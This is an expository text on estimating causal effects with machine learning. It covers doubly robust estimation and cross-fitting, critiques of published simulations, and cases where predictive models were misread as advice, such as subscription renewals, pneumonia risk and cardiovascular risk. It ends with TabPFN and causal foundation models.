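The weighted errors add up to −120 for customers with a coupon and +120 for those without. Dividing by the 1,000 customers gives corrections of −0.12 and +0.12, and the estimate becomes 0.24 − 0.12 − 0.12 = 0, the true effect.

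If the outcome model includes loyalty but the propensity model wrongly gives everyone a 50% chance of a coupon, the errors within each group cancel and the estimate is again zero. Statisticians call this estimator doubly robust because only one of the two models has to be right. If both models leave out loyalty, the estimate stays at 0.24.

The DR-learner estimates effects that vary with W by training another model to predict the same φ from W. The model's prediction at W = w is the estimate of τ(w).

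Targeted maximum likelihood estimation (TMLE) adjusts the predictions before subtracting them. In its simplest version, it calculates H = X/ê(W) − (1 − X)/(1 − ê(W)) for each case, regresses the prediction errors on H, and adds the resulting slope times H to the predictions. In the coupon example, the slope is −0.0384. Switching a customer from no coupon to a coupon raises H by 1/0.8 + 1/0.2 = 6.25, so the adjustment changes the estimated effect by −0.0384 × 6.25 = −0.24, which again brings it to zero. For yes-or-no outcomes, analysts usually make the adjustment on the log-odds scale, which keeps every prediction between 0 and 1. AIPW lacks this safeguard, so a few cases with very small probabilities can push its estimate outside the possible range.

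These corrections apply to controlled direct effects, the kind that Li and colleagues estimate, as well as to total effects. *Statistical Learning in Mediation Analysis* (Benkeser, Diáz and Carone, 2021) covers g-computation, weighting and doubly robust estimation for controlled direct effects.

### Cross-fitting

Flexible models overfit their training data, which causes a separate bias. Suppose the prediction m̂(Wᵢ) lies a tenth of the way from the true average m(Wᵢ) to case i's own outcome. The gap between the two includes the effect of the treatment, so subtracting the prediction removes a tenth of that effect and makes the double machine learning estimate 10% too small.

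Chernozhukov and colleagues give an example where the absorbed share shrinks as the number of cases N grows, but more slowly than the standard error. If the share is 1/N^0.4, it is 2.5% with 10,000 cases and 0.4% with a million. For an effect of 1 and typical noise, the standard error would be about 0.01 with 10,000 cases and 0.001 with a million. The bias therefore grows from 2.5 to 4 standard errors, even though the predictions become extremely accurate.

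The remedy is to keep each case out of the models that predict it. In cross-fitting, an analyst

1. divides the data at random into parts, often five,
2. trains the nuisance functions on all the parts except one,
3. uses them to calculate residuals, or φ, for the part left out, and
4. repeats this for every part and combines the results.

Every case contributes to the final estimate, so less information is lost than if half the data were used only for training. *Meta-Learners for Estimation of Causal Effects* (2022) describes a stricter scheme that trains each nuisance function on a separate part of the data. In theory this removes the bias faster, but each model is trained on fewer cases.

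Cross-fitting can also be used with a plug-in estimate, but it would not remove regularisation bias, because a model that has dropped the confounder will also leave it out when predicting new cases.

### Eleven methods on two graphs

Li and colleagues compared six predictive models from the scikit-learn library with five causal estimators from the EconML library. The predictive models were a linear regression, a linear model fitted by stochastic gradient descent, a decision tree, a random forest, gradient boosting and a neural network. The causal estimators were three kinds of double machine learning (linear, kernel-based and causal forest) and two DR-learners (linear and forest).

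In the first graph, a hidden variable U affects five binary features, each of which equals 1 with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U)). Four of them are the parents of the outcome:

Y = 1 + 1.5·X₁ + 1.5·X₂ + 1.5·X₃ + 1.5·X₄ + noise.

X₅ does not appear in the equation for Y. The second graph uses the same equation but adds arrows among the parents, X₁ → X₂ → X₃ ← X₄. In both graphs, U and the noise each have a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.

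The treatment was always X₁, because the causal estimators need a treatment chosen in advance. For each graph, Li and colleagues generated 30 data sets at each of six sizes from 2,000 to 20,000 cases, and gave every method either the four parents or all the features. The table averages the published biases over the methods in each group.

| Inputs | Cases | Graph 1, predictive | Graph 1, causal | Graph 2, predictive | Graph 2, causal |
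|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parents | 2,000 | 12.7 | 12.1 | 12.8 | 13.1 |
| Parents | 20,000 | 4.2 | 3.8 | 4.1 | 4.0 |
| All features | 2,000 | 32.8 | 31.4 | 29.6 | 31.6 |
| All features | 20,000 | 29.3 | 30.1 | 29.7 | 30.3 |

With the parents as inputs and 20,000 cases, the individual methods range from 3.1 to 5.7, and the two groups overlap almost completely. Li and colleagues conclude that, when their conditions hold, a predictive model can estimate effects as accurately as methods designed for the purpose.

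The paper does not define the unit of bias. The figures are probably average absolute errors, because they shrink as random error does when the sample grows. Ten times as much data should divide random error by √10, or about 3.2, and the average over all eleven methods falls by a factor of 3.1 in the first graph and 3.2 in the second. So there is no sign of a bias that would remain with more data when the inputs are the parents.

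But the size of the errors is puzzling. With 20,000 cases, a linear regression on the four parents should miss the true coefficient by about 0.012 on average. That is 1.2 if the errors are reported in hundredths of a point of Y, or 0.8 if they are reported as a percentage of the true effect, but the published figure for the first graph is 3.8. Li and colleagues calculated the true effect from the data instead of taking 1.5 from the equation, which may explain part of the gap.

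The paper also describes the ranges around the figures, such as 3.8 ± 3.5, as confidence intervals, but ranges that wide look like standard deviations across the 30 data sets. The uncertainty of the average would be smaller by a factor of √30, or about 5.5. By that measure, some methods do differ. In the second graph, the causal forest's 3.1 is clearly better than the 5.3 of kernel-based double machine learning and the 5.7 of the linear model fitted by stochastic gradient descent. But both groups have methods among the best and the worst, so this does not change the comparison between the groups.

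### A bias that should not be there

With all the features as inputs, every method has a bias near 30, and more data does not reduce it. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that using only the parents greatly improves the estimates. But according to their own equations, the extra feature should make almost no difference.

In both graphs, X₅ is neither a direct cause nor an effect of the outcome, so the correct coefficient of X₁ is 1.5 whether or not the model includes X₅. Even adding the hidden U to the inputs would cause no lasting bias. Including X₅ makes the estimate slightly noisier, but in the first graph its correlation with each parent is only about 0.17, which raises the variance of a linear regression's estimate by about 1%. The published error of that regression with 20,000 cases should therefore have stayed near 3.8, but it rose to 29.8.

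Including an effect of the outcome among the inputs would produce a lasting bias of this kind, as the price did in the wine simulation. It would also affect all eleven methods similarly, since they would all be adjusting for the wrong variable. Perhaps the data Li and colleagues used differed from their printed equations, but that is only a guess. Their paper does not link to the simulation code. The later experiments by Cheng and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the 2023 paper, measure how many direct causes a model finds instead of how accurately it estimates an effect. The bias near 30 remains unexplained, so it should not count as evidence for deleting harmless features.

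### How hard the test was

This puzzle does not affect the results with parents as inputs, and the simulation did contain confounding. In the first graph, comparing cases with X₁ = 1 and X₁ = 0 without adjustment would give a difference of about 2.28 instead of 1.5. All the methods removed most of that error.

But in this design, leaving out the treatment or a confounder would make an algorithm's predictions much worse. Dropping X₁ from the first graph's model would raise the mean squared error from 1 to about 1.52, an increase about 70 times the 0.0076 in the example of regularisation bias. The other three parents matter just as much to the prediction, so predicting well and estimating the effect well require the same features.

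The data also cover the possible inputs unusually well. Four binary parents have only 16 possible combinations, and in the first graph even the rarest makes up about 4.5% of cases, or 900 out of 20,000. A decision tree can give each combination its own leaf and average the outcomes there. The probability of treatment stays between about 0.31 and 0.69 whatever the other parents' values, so no method has to extrapolate.

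The outcome equation also suits almost every method. It is additive, so a linear regression is correctly specified. The effect of X₁ is the same for everyone, which is the simplest form an effect can take. According to *Estimating Individual Treatment Effects using Non-Parametric Regression Models* (2020), S-learners should do well when the effect has a simple form.

The second graph is hardly a harder test than the first. X₁ now affects X₂, and through it X₃, so two of the other inputs are mediators, which the standard theory for the causal estimators doesn't allow. But in Li and colleagues' equations, X₁ barely changes the averages of these mediators, so the total effect (about 1.53) is too close to the direct effect (1.5) to show whether a method estimated the wrong one.

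The comparison also did not cover confidence intervals, a main reason for using double machine learning. An S-learner built from a random forest gives an estimate but no simple formula for its likely error.

When Künzel and colleagues reanalysed a field experiment, they found that the choice of method mattered less with more data. Researchers in Michigan had sent 38,218 registered voters a letter that listed their neighbours' voting records and threatened to publish an updated list, and compared them with 191,243 voters who received nothing. The letter raised turnout by about 8 percentage points. With so many people and only seven features, most of them discrete, the S-, T- and X-learners all gave similar estimates of how the effect varied, and the correlation between the S- and T-learners' estimates was 0.99. Künzel and colleagues then simulated smaller samples based on the same data, and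 in these the X-learner was the most accurate and the T-learner the least. Li and colleagues' data, with even fewer features and a constant effect, resemble the full experiment more than the small samples.

Other simulations do find differences between the methods. *Meta-Learners for Estimation of Causal Effects* reviews several. In one, by Knaus, Lechner and Strittmatter, no estimator was best in every setting, but those that modelled both the outcome and the treatment were substantially more robust, and the DR- and R-learners did especially well. *Dirichlet-Tree Allocation Priors for Bayesian Causal Forests* (2026) cites further simulations to support treating the X- and R-learners as strong choices. However, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *TabPFN*, report that a general-purpose predictor can sometimes beat these specialised methods even when effects vary between people.

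## Subscription renewals and patient risk: predictions misread as advice

Li and colleagues chose the treatment in advance and knew which features the estimate needed. In practice, people often take advice from a model built for another purpose. A company may train a model to forecast how many subscriptions its customers will renew, and a second team may then use it to decide how to persuade more customers to renew. Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues simulate this situation with 10,000 customers in *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*. They wrote the simulation's equations themselves, so they could compare what the model shows with the true effect of each feature.

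### What the renewal model shows

The model uses eight features to predict whether a customer will renew: the discount offered, advertising spent on the customer, monthly usage, time since the last upgrade, bugs reported, sales calls, all interactions with the company, and the state of the economy. The data don't include how much the customer needs the product or how many bugs the customer encountered, both of which affect renewal.

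Dillon and colleagues trained the model with XGBoost, a program for gradient boosting, and examined it with SHAP, a family of methods that includes TreeSHAP. For each customer, SHAP takes the difference between the model's prediction and the average prediction and divides it among the features. A feature's share is the change in the prediction when its value becomes available to the model, averaged over every order in which the features could be added.

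Plotting these shares against the feature's values gives a curve that looks like an effect. If the model is a sum of separate functions of the features, and the values of features not yet available are taken from other customers, the curve is the partial dependence plot shifted so that its average is zero. Reading it causally therefore requires the same assumptions. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, observe that researchers rarely state those assumptions and that the assumptions hold even less often.

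The table compares the model with the true effects, which are calculated from the equations. Effects are in log-odds. Near a 50% chance of renewal, a change of 0.1 in log-odds shifts that chance by about 2.5 percentage points.

| Change | True effect on renewal | Effect in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Economy goes from worst to best | +0.70 | About right |
| More ad spend | 0 | Positive |
| One more sales call | +0.27 | Positive, but too small |
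| Discount 10 percentage points larger | +0.035 | Negative |
| One more bug reported | 0 | Positive |

Discount, ad spend and bugs reported had the largest SHAP values, but those values misrepresent the causal effects of all three. A manager who acted on them would cut discounts, which would slightly reduce renewals, and buy advertising that has no effect on renewals.

The model correctly estimates the economy's effect on renewal because, in this simulation, the economy is unrelated to every other cause of renewal, recorded or not. This means that nothing confounds its effect and no other feature can act as a proxy for it. Dillon and colleagues note that such independence is uncommon unless the data include an experiment.

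### What double machine learning repairs

The model's result for ad spend is misleading even though the data contain all of ad spend's confounders. The company spends most on customers who use the product a lot or have just had an upgrade, and both make renewal more likely. With these two features in the data, the best possible model would ignore ad spend, so the error comes from estimation. It is an example of regularisation bias. XGBoost's regularisation favours simpler models, which led it to rely on ad spend as a single summary of the two causes.

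Double machine learning, which also predicts ad spend from the other features, found no evidence of an effect (P = 0.85). This is the right answer, but such a result would not prove to a real company that advertising is useless. In the equations, usage and the last upgrade determine more than 99.9% of the variation in ad spend. Even with perfect adjustment, the estimated effect of a typical difference in ad spend on the renewal rate would have a standard error of about 15 percentage points, so the data could not rule out a large effect.

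For sales calls, however, the model misses part of a real effect. One more call raises the log-odds of renewal by 0.035 directly, by 0.105 through the extra customer interaction, and by about 0.126 by increasing the customer's need for the product, for a total of about 0.27. With interactions held fixed, even a perfect model could show at most 0.16, and XGBoost attributed most of the effect to interactions. Double machine learning has the same limitation if the analyst adjusts for interactions.

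Dillon and colleagues suggest removing interactions from the model. According to their own graph, this is not quite enough, because calls affect product need, and the discount, usage and bugs reported all depend on need. Holding those three fixed hides another part of the effect of calls. The model they actually fitted as a remedy has sales calls as its only feature, and it came closer to the true effect. It works because nothing in the simulation influences which customers receive calls. If sales staff called the most promising customers, the same model would exaggerate the effect.

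### What it cannot repair

The discount misleads because product need is missing from the data. Sales staff offer larger discounts to customers who seem less interested. In the equations, customers whose discount is 10 points larger have a product need about 0.66 units lower on average, and each unit of need adds 1.26 to the log-odds. The omitted-variable formula gives a bias of roughly

1.26 × (−0.66) = −0.83,

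compared with a true effect of +0.035. The other features carry some information about need, which reduces the bias, but not by nearly enough. Double machine learning also estimated a large negative effect, even after adjusting for every other recorded feature.

The estimated effect of bugs reported is biased in the opposite direction. Customers who need the product use it more, encounter more bugs, report a larger share of them, and tend to renew. In the simulation, reporting a bug has no effect on renewal, while encountering one slightly reduces the chance of renewal.

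Neither error is visible in the data. Dillon and colleagues group the features by how much their information about renewal overlaps, and this correctly identifies usage and upgrades as possible confounders of ad spend. But the discount and bugs reported look fairly independent of the other features, because the variable that confounds them is missing from the data. Only someone who knows how the sales staff choose discounts would suspect a problem.

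The company could solve this problem with an experiment. In the simulation, a random number already determines part of each discount. If the company had recorded that number, it could have compared customers who received larger and smaller discounts by chance. When an experiment is impossible, Dillon and colleagues recommend looking for partial randomness, such as an instrumental variable or a rule that gives a discount to everyone above a revenue threshold and nobody below it.

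### Asthma and pneumonia

A misleading model can harm patients. In the mid-1990s, a project on the cost of health care trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die. The aim was to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat the others at home. Caruana, Lou and colleagues recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that one system, which produced readable rules, learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die.

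The pattern was real because patients with asthma who caught pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. The researchers assumed their neural networks had learned the pattern too. They knew how to correct it, but could not tell what other dangerous patterns the networks had learned. They therefore chose logistic regression for use with patients, although it was much less accurate on one dataset. It gave a patient who died a higher risk than one who survived 77% of the time, compared with 86% for the networks.

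Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues analysed 14,199 patients from the project, 10.86% of whom had died. Their new model adds up a separate curve for each of 46 features and a few terms for pairs of features, so a doctor can inspect every part of it. It was slightly more accurate than a random forest (85.8% against 84.6% on the same measure). It again associated asthma with lower risk, and it did the same for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect that those patients also received earlier or more aggressive care. They propose to "repair" the model by deleting the asthma term or redrawing it so that asthma increases the risk.

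To see what the original prediction means, one can write it as

P(death | asthma) = Σ P(death | asthma, care) P(care | asthma),

where the sum runs over the kinds of care. The last factor is the hospital's policy. Suppose that 90% of patients with asthma go to intensive care, where 5% die, and 10% go to an ordinary ward, where 15% die. Their risk is then 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 15% = 6%, and a model that predicts 6% is correct. Suppose also that 25% of them would die at home. If the hospital starts to send home everyone whose predicted risk is below 10%, the model will be wrong by a factor of four for precisely the patients whose care has changed.

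The model may be right about the total effect of asthma under the old policy. Care is a mediator between asthma and death, so having asthma may have made death from pneumonia less likely. But a hospital needs to know the effect of where it treats people, which it can decide, rather than the effect of asthma, which it cannot.

*Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* (Lasko, Strobl and Stead, 2023) describes this as using a model to answer the wrong question. The model estimated patients' probability of survival with the usual hospital care, but its users wanted to know their probability of survival without that care. The original researchers had explicitly assumed that the two probabilities would be similar for low-risk patients. The paper criticises later work for repairing the asthma term instead of pointing out that this assumption had failed.

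The criticism is fair. If everyone else has a risk of 11%, deleting the term moves the prediction for patients with asthma from 6% to roughly 11%, which is neither their risk in hospital nor their risk at home. We cannot estimate the 25% risk at home from the data either, because they cover only patients in hospital, so positivity fails completely for treatment at home. Still, this argument was possible only because people could read the model, and Caruana and colleagues themselves warn that their curves show correlations.

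*Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (2023) also traces the error to the choice of target, but defines the right target as the risk of death if all patients received care of the same quality. This target would remove the advantage that patients with asthma had. It is still not specific enough for deciding whom to admit, because patients could rank differently under equal care at home than under equal care in hospital.

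### Risk under current care

van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2024), in *The risks of risk assessment*, argue that the same problem affects many models that doctors use today. A model that ignores treatment estimates the risk "under current care". British doctors use one called QRISK3, which predicts the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, to help decide who should take statins. Its developers ignored the statins that patients began to take during those ten years. Someone may therefore appear to be at low risk because similar people later took statins, and a doctor who withholds them on that basis removes the reason for the low risk.

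Adding the treatment to the model does not solve this by itself. The PREDICT study developed a model of five-year cardiovascular risk from the records of more than 400,000 people in New Zealand, and included whether they took drugs for high blood pressure. For one woman who smokes and takes the drugs, the model estimates a risk of 11%. If a doctor changes the drug entry to "no" and nothing else, the estimate falls to 8%. The drugs almost certainly do not cause heart disease. More likely, the estimate falls because people take the drugs for earlier high blood pressure, which also raises their risk and is not included in the model.

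Some developers instead restrict the data to patients who had the treatment, or to those who did not. This conditions on the treatment just as including it as a feature would, so the same confounding remains. It also leaves out the comparison between treating and not treating, which the decision requires. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 58 studies of models for patients on heart-lung machines. All 58 used only patients who had received the therapy, yet the stated main aim of 11 was to help doctors decide whether to start it.

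Adjusting for more features can also make causal estimates worse. A model of deaths from Covid among more than 17 million British adults gave current smokers a lower risk than non-smokers. French policymakers at first took this as evidence that smoking protects people, and nearly left smokers out of measures to shield the vulnerable. But the model also included respiratory disease, which smoking causes, and holding it fixed hides some of the harm. If a genetic weakness causes both respiratory disease and death from Covid, then respiratory disease is a collider, a shared effect of smoking and the weakness, and holding it fixed may also make smoking look protective.

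Dillon and colleagues advise analysts who are unsure about a feature to adjust for it, arguing that this usually hides a real effect rather than creating a false one. The smoking example shows how this advice can fail. *cc-Shapley* (2026) similarly notes that a feature can receive negative SHAP values because of a collider or because it really lowers the outcome, and that the values alone do not show which.

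van Geloven and colleagues recommend that developers state which treatment decision a model should support, and then estimate

E[Y | do(A = a), X = x]

for each option a, given the patient's features x. They call this prediction under intervention. Ordinary predictive methods are enough if the data come from a randomised trial, but trials are often small and exclude many kinds of patient. With other data, the remaining features have to form a valid adjustment set for the treatment.

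### Fixing the effect of a drug in advance

When no such set is available, a developer can take the drug's effect from trials and use the patient records only to fit the rest of the model. Normally, an algorithm chooses all the coefficients to fit the data as closely as possible. Here, the developer fixes the drug's coefficient at the value from the trials, and the algorithm chooses only the others.

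The advice depends heavily on the method. The table shows five models' estimates of the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease for a 65-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes, a systolic blood pressure of 140 and high cholesterol. All five models were fitted to English general-practice records. Calibration error is the average gap between predicted and observed risk among women, in percentage points.

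| Model | Risk with blood-pressure drugs | Risk without | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 17.7% | 15.3% | 0.1 |
| Drug effect fixed | 12.8% | 17.3% | 0.1 |
| Drug effect fixed, blood pressure before treatment | 13.0% | 17.5% | 0.1 |
| Effects of three risk factors fixed | 12.0% | 18.7% | 0.5 |
| Two-component | 10.7% | 16.9% | 0.1 |

Like PREDICT, the conventional model gives the drug's coefficient the wrong sign. Fixing the coefficient corrects the sign with hardly any loss of accuracy, but the model then counts the drugs' benefit twice at the next appointment. Suppose the woman takes the drugs and returns three months later with a blood pressure of 120. Entering the new reading lowers her predicted risk on the drugs from 12.8% to 11.1%. But the drugs work by lowering blood pressure, so the coefficient already includes the benefit of the lower reading.

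The third model avoids this by always using her blood pressure from before treatment, so its predictions for her stay the same at the second visit. This is practical for one drug that acts through one measurement. It becomes unmanageable for a patient who may also take statins, change her diet and exercise more, because the doctor would need to know what every measurement would have been without any of these changes.

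The fourth model handles many interventions by fixing the effects of blood pressure, cholesterol and body mass index instead of the effects of particular drugs. Each additional point of systolic blood pressure multiplies the hazard, the rate at which the disease occurs, by 1.025. A 20-point reduction therefore divides the hazard by 1.025²⁰, or about 1.64, whatever caused the reduction. The doctor only has to estimate how much an intervention would change the three measurements.

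This flexibility makes the predictions less accurate, because in the records a patient's blood pressure also carries information about age-related damage, past illness and other things that a causal coefficient is meant to exclude. The average calibration error rises from 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points, and the error is at least 1.4 points for one woman in ten. The ranking of patients hardly changes, with both this model and the conventional one ranking a woman who develops the disease earlier above one who does not about 87% of the time.

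The two-component model recovers the lost accuracy by separating the two tasks:

log hazard = b(values at the first visit) + i(changes since then).

The baseline part, b, is an ordinary predictive model whose coefficients need no causal meaning. The intervention part, i, contains only the fixed causal effects and applies them to changes. At the first visit nothing has changed, so i is zero and the prediction is as accurate as b. If the woman later lowers her body mass index from 30 to 25 and her cholesterol by 1 unit, i reduces her predicted risk from 16.9% to 12.8%. Another calculation, starting from 12.8%, estimates how much further drugs could lower it.

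A drawback is that the model needs data from the first visit, which may have been on an arbitrary date and at another practice. The model also assumes that every change since then results from an intervention, although blood pressure tends to rise with age. Finally, it assumes that a lower reading is equally beneficial whether it comes from a drug or from exercise.

The calibration figures provide little evidence that the effects themselves are right. For the models with fixed effects, the comparison uses outcomes adjusted to what would have happened under the intended treatment, and the adjustment uses the same fixed effects. The comparison therefore tests the rest of the model while assuming that the effects are right. An alternative check without that assumption made the two-component model look miscalibrated, but it gave enormous weight to a few patients. When applied to the drug effects,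 it also reversed their signs, which suggests that it was confounded. Trials remain the main evidence for the effects, and their patients may differ from those in an ordinary practice.

### Training a model along a causal graph

Fixing coefficients requires a known effect for each intervention. An analyst who knows the causal graph but not the sizes of the effects can instead use the data to learn how each variable depends on its parents. Zapata Gonzalez (2026), in *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models for Decision Support*, trains a separate model for each variable that has parents, with only those parents as inputs. To answer a "what if" question, the analyst sets one variable to a new value, predicts the variables downstream of it in order, and feeds the results into the model for the outcome. Loftus and colleagues' total dependence plots also account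 for changes in downstream features, but use an ordinary predictive model for the outcome.

The main test uses a simulated factory, where the models predict the energy use of each production batch. Batch size affects both energy use and the number of workers, but the number of workers does not affect energy use. Zapata Gonzalez trained six algorithms on 8,000 batches, once with all the features and once following the causal graph. The models then predicted energy use for 8,000 new batches, both as they were and if every batch were set to 300 units, do(size = 300). The table shows the total error as a percentage of total energy use.

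| Algorithm | New batches, all features | New batches, graph | What if, all features | What if, graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic regression | 0.7 | 0.1 | 42.4 | 0.3 |
| Additive model | 0.2 | 0.1 | 10.2 | 0.4 |
| Linear regression | 0.7 | 9.5 | 41.5 | 6.2 |
| Neural network | 2.0 | 12.6 | 42.3 | 0.6 |
| XGBoost | 3.4 | 3.6 | 11.5 | 0.7 |
| Random forest | 7.8 | 7.6 | 8.7 | 0.7 |

Neither way of training is consistently better on new batches, but the worst model trained according to the graph beats the best ordinary one on the "what if" question. Test accuracy did not reveal this difference. For example, symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the data, had an error below 1% on new batches when it used all the features, but 42% on the question about size.

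Entering 300 for the batch size doesn't change the model's prediction because its formula contains productivity and the number of workers, but not batch size. As with ad spend, the data included the true cause, but the algorithm selected a stand-in, here the number of workers, which follows batch size closely enough to replace it in the formula. The published errors imply that the intervention raises average energy use by about 38%, and the model predicts none of this increase.

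However, the comparison is somewhat unfair to the ordinary models. The correct answers account for changes in everything downstream of batch size, while the ordinary models had to predict with the other features at their old values. Some of their error may come from this difference between direct and total effects rather than from how they learned. Giving them the updated values of the other features would have separated the two explanations.

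In the published figures, four of the six models trained along the graph did better on the "what if" question than on new batches, although Zapata Gonzalez also states that every model did worse. The neural network's error was 12.6% on new batches and 0.6% on the "what if" question. Perhaps fixing the size removed the unusual batches that had caused the largest errors. If so, a different question, such as one about very large batches, could produce much larger errors.

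Four benchmark datasets from other researchers give weaker support. On new cases, the best model using all the features had a median error of 24.3%, and the best model trained along the graph had 25.0%. On questions about interventions, training along the graph reduced every algorithm's error by at least 6 percentage points, but the lowest error was still 104%. Zapata Gonzalez calculated these errors on rescaled data, where answering zero every time would give an error of exactly 100%, so the typical answer was still not useful.

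In both experiments, the models also received the correct graph. Zapata Gonzalez acknowledges that this is an important limitation, because a real factory would have to draw its graph from experience or infer it from data. Mistakenly adding an arrow from workers to energy use would bring back the misleading feature, and omitting the arrow from batch size would remove a real cause.

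## TabPFN, a general-purpose predictor, used to estimate effects that vary between people

TabPFN, which Noah Hollmann and colleagues described in Nature in 2025, is a transformer, the kind of neural network behind large language models. Its developers trained it once, on about 130 million artificial tables, whereas XGBoost and the other predictive models in the earlier sections start from scratch with every new data set. An analyst gives TabPFN a table of cases with known outcomes, along with the features of further cases, and it predicts the missing outcomes without more training. On small and medium-sized tables, it often predicts better than forests and boosting. Several researchers have therefore put it inside the S-, T-, X- and DR-learners to see how much a better predictor improves estimates of effects that vary between people.

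### Learning from artificial tables

Zhang and colleagues explain TabPFN as an approximation to Bayesian prediction. A Bayesian starts with a prior, which lists the processes that might have generated the data and gives each a probability. The data D then raise the probability of the processes that fit them well and lower the others. The prediction for a case with features x is an average over all the processes π:

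p(y | x, D) = Σ_π p(y | x, π) P(π | D).

Suppose only two processes are possible, and both are equally likely. Customers buy with probability 0.8 under the first and 0.5 under the second. If all three customers in the data bought, the probability of the first process rises from 0.5 to 0.8³/(0.8³ + 0.5³) = 0.80. The predicted probability that a fourth customer buys is 0.80 × 0.8 + 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.74.

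With a realistic prior, this calculation is usually far too slow, so TabPFN learns to predict the answers instead. Its developers draw a process from the prior, use it to generate a table, hide some of the outcomes and train the network to predict them. In the example, among artificial tables in which the first three customers bought something, the fourth also did in 74%. Training rewards accurate probabilities, so the network learns to predict 0.74 without calculating the probability of either process. Such a network is called a prior-data fitted network, or PFN.

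Each artificial process that generates TabPFN's training tables is a causal graph in which small neural networks or decision trees compute every variable from its parents. TabPFN is still not a causal model, because the hidden outcomes it learns to predict come from the same process as the rest of the table, without any intervention. A plug-in effect estimate from TabPFN therefore needs the same identification assumptions as one from a linear regression.

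### Six simulated populations

Zhang and colleagues compared TabPFN with AutoML, a program that tries several popular algorithms and keeps the one that does best in cross-validation. They used each of them in the four learners, which gave eight estimators. The other two estimators were R-learners based on AutoML, because TabPFN could not run the weighted regression that an R-learner needs. One of these two was given the true nuisance functions.

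The simulated cases had six features W, a treatment X and the outcome

Y = b(W) + (X − 0.5)·τ(W) + noise,

where τ(W) is the effect of the treatment. Six setups used different functions for b, for τ and for the probability of treatment. With three sample sizes (500, 1,000 and 2,000) and three noise levels, there were 54 configurations, nine for each setup. The researchers generated 100 data sets for each configuration and recorded the median of the mean squared error in the estimated effects.

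An estimator based on TabPFN had the lowest error in all 54. The table counts how often each learner came first.

| Setup | Learner with the lowest error |
|---|---|
| A: complicated outcome and treatment rule, simple effect | X (6), S (2), DR (1) |
| B: randomised treatment, complicated outcome and effect | X (9) |
| C: same effect for everyone | DR (9) |
| D: treated and untreated outcomes follow unrelated functions | T (9) |
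| E: strong confounding, effect jumps between −1 and 1 | X (6), DR (3) |
| F: strong confounding, smooth effect | S (6), X (3) |

Replacing AutoML with TabPFN in the same learner reduced the error in 209 of 216 comparisons. The seven exceptions were all S-learners in Setup D, where a single model gains nothing from fitting treated and untreated cases together. AutoML had only 60 seconds for each search, so a longer search might have narrowed the gap in the other comparisons.

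The choice of learner still mattered a great deal. In Setup C, with 2,000 cases and medium noise, the T-learner's error with TabPFN was 0.0175, about twelve times the DR-learner's 0.0014. In Setup E, with 2,000 cases and the least noise, the S-learner with TabPFN had an error of 0.077, compared with 0.029 for the DR-learner with AutoML. The plug-in estimate was therefore less accurate than the corrected one, even though it used the better predictor. Regularisation bias may explain this, since confounding is strong in Setup E.

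An estimator can also rank first without estimating well how the effect varies between people. In Setup A, the effect is 0.2 + (W₁ + W₂)/2, with each feature uniformly distributed between −0.5 and 0.5. Its variance is 1/24, or about 0.042, which is also the mean squared error from assigning everyone the true average effect. In three of the nine configurations, all with noisy outcomes and at most 1,000 cases, even the best of the ten estimators had a larger error.

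### Strong selection and unfamiliar data

TabPFN did less well when the features strongly influenced who received the treatment. Zhang and colleagues tested this with data from a 2017 competition, which combined the real features of 4,302 participants in a study of premature infants with simulated treatments and outcomes. All four learners matched or beat the 16 existing methods when the influence was weak. The researchers suspect that regularisation bias made the learners less accurate when it was strong.

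They borrowed a remedy from Bayesian causal forests, a method designed to avoid this bias. An analyst predicts each case's probability of treatment and adds the prediction to the features. This column summarises in one number everything that makes treatment likely, so a model biased towards simple functions can use it to account for confounding. Without it, the treatment itself may be the simplest summary available, as ad spend was in the simulation of subscription renewals. The remedy improved the S-, T- and X-learners, the X-learner most of all, and made them competitive with the best methods.

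Zhang and colleagues tested TabPFN on outcomes generated from a linear equation with 100 features, each with a coefficient of 1. TabPFN predicted much worse than an ordinary linear regression, and larger samples did not help. They suggest that such equations are rare among the artificial tables used to train TabPFN, but they could not check because the developers have not released the tables. Outcomes with many small causes are not unusual, and if those causes are also confounders, TabPFN's errors could affect the estimated treatment effect.

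### Networks trained to predict interventions

The developers of an artificial table know all the equations behind it, so they can also calculate what an intervention would do. They use this to train causal foundation models, repeating four steps that Stith and colleagues describe.

1. Draw a causal process from the prior.
2. Generate a table of ordinary observations from it.
3. Replace the equation for the treatment with a fixed value, run the remaining equations and record the result.
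4. Train the network to predict the result of step 3 from the table in step 2.

TabPFN's training has no equivalent of step 3. Real data could not supply enough examples for that step, because nobody sees the same person both with and without a treatment. Once trained, the network takes a real table and returns estimated effects without the analyst having to fit any nuisance functions.

Developers make the causal assumptions at step 1, when they choose which processes to include in the prior. CausalPFN's prior contains only processes in which adjusting for the recorded features removes all confounding and positivity holds. Do-PFN's prior also includes processes with hidden confounders. CausalFM consists of three networks with separate priors: one for data with recorded confounders, one for data with a suitable mediator and one for data with an instrument.

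The two coupon shops that never recorded loyalty illustrate this. Their records are identical, but the coupon has no effect in the first shop and an effect of 0.24 in the second. Suppose a prior contains just these two shops, with equal probability. Both fit the records equally well, so they stay equally probable however many customers the records cover, and the average estimate is 0.12, which is wrong for both. Excluding hidden confounders from the prior leaves only the second shop, so the estimate becomes 0.24 with no uncertainty.

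Stith and colleagues cite a general result by CausalPFN's developers. As the data grow, the network's estimate converges to the true average outcome under each treatment if and only if that average is identified within the set of processes in the prior. Identification is therefore still necessary when a network is trained on simulated interventions. The assumptions it requires are built into the prior, where most users will not see them, since they only supply a table and receive a number.

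A prior can also distort estimates when the data identify the effect. Stith and colleagues report evidence that some existing models are biased because their priors contain mostly weak confounding. Other researchers found errors when users included a feature that the treatment affects. One newer model lets the user state which variables are known to cause others, which makes its estimates considerably more accurate.

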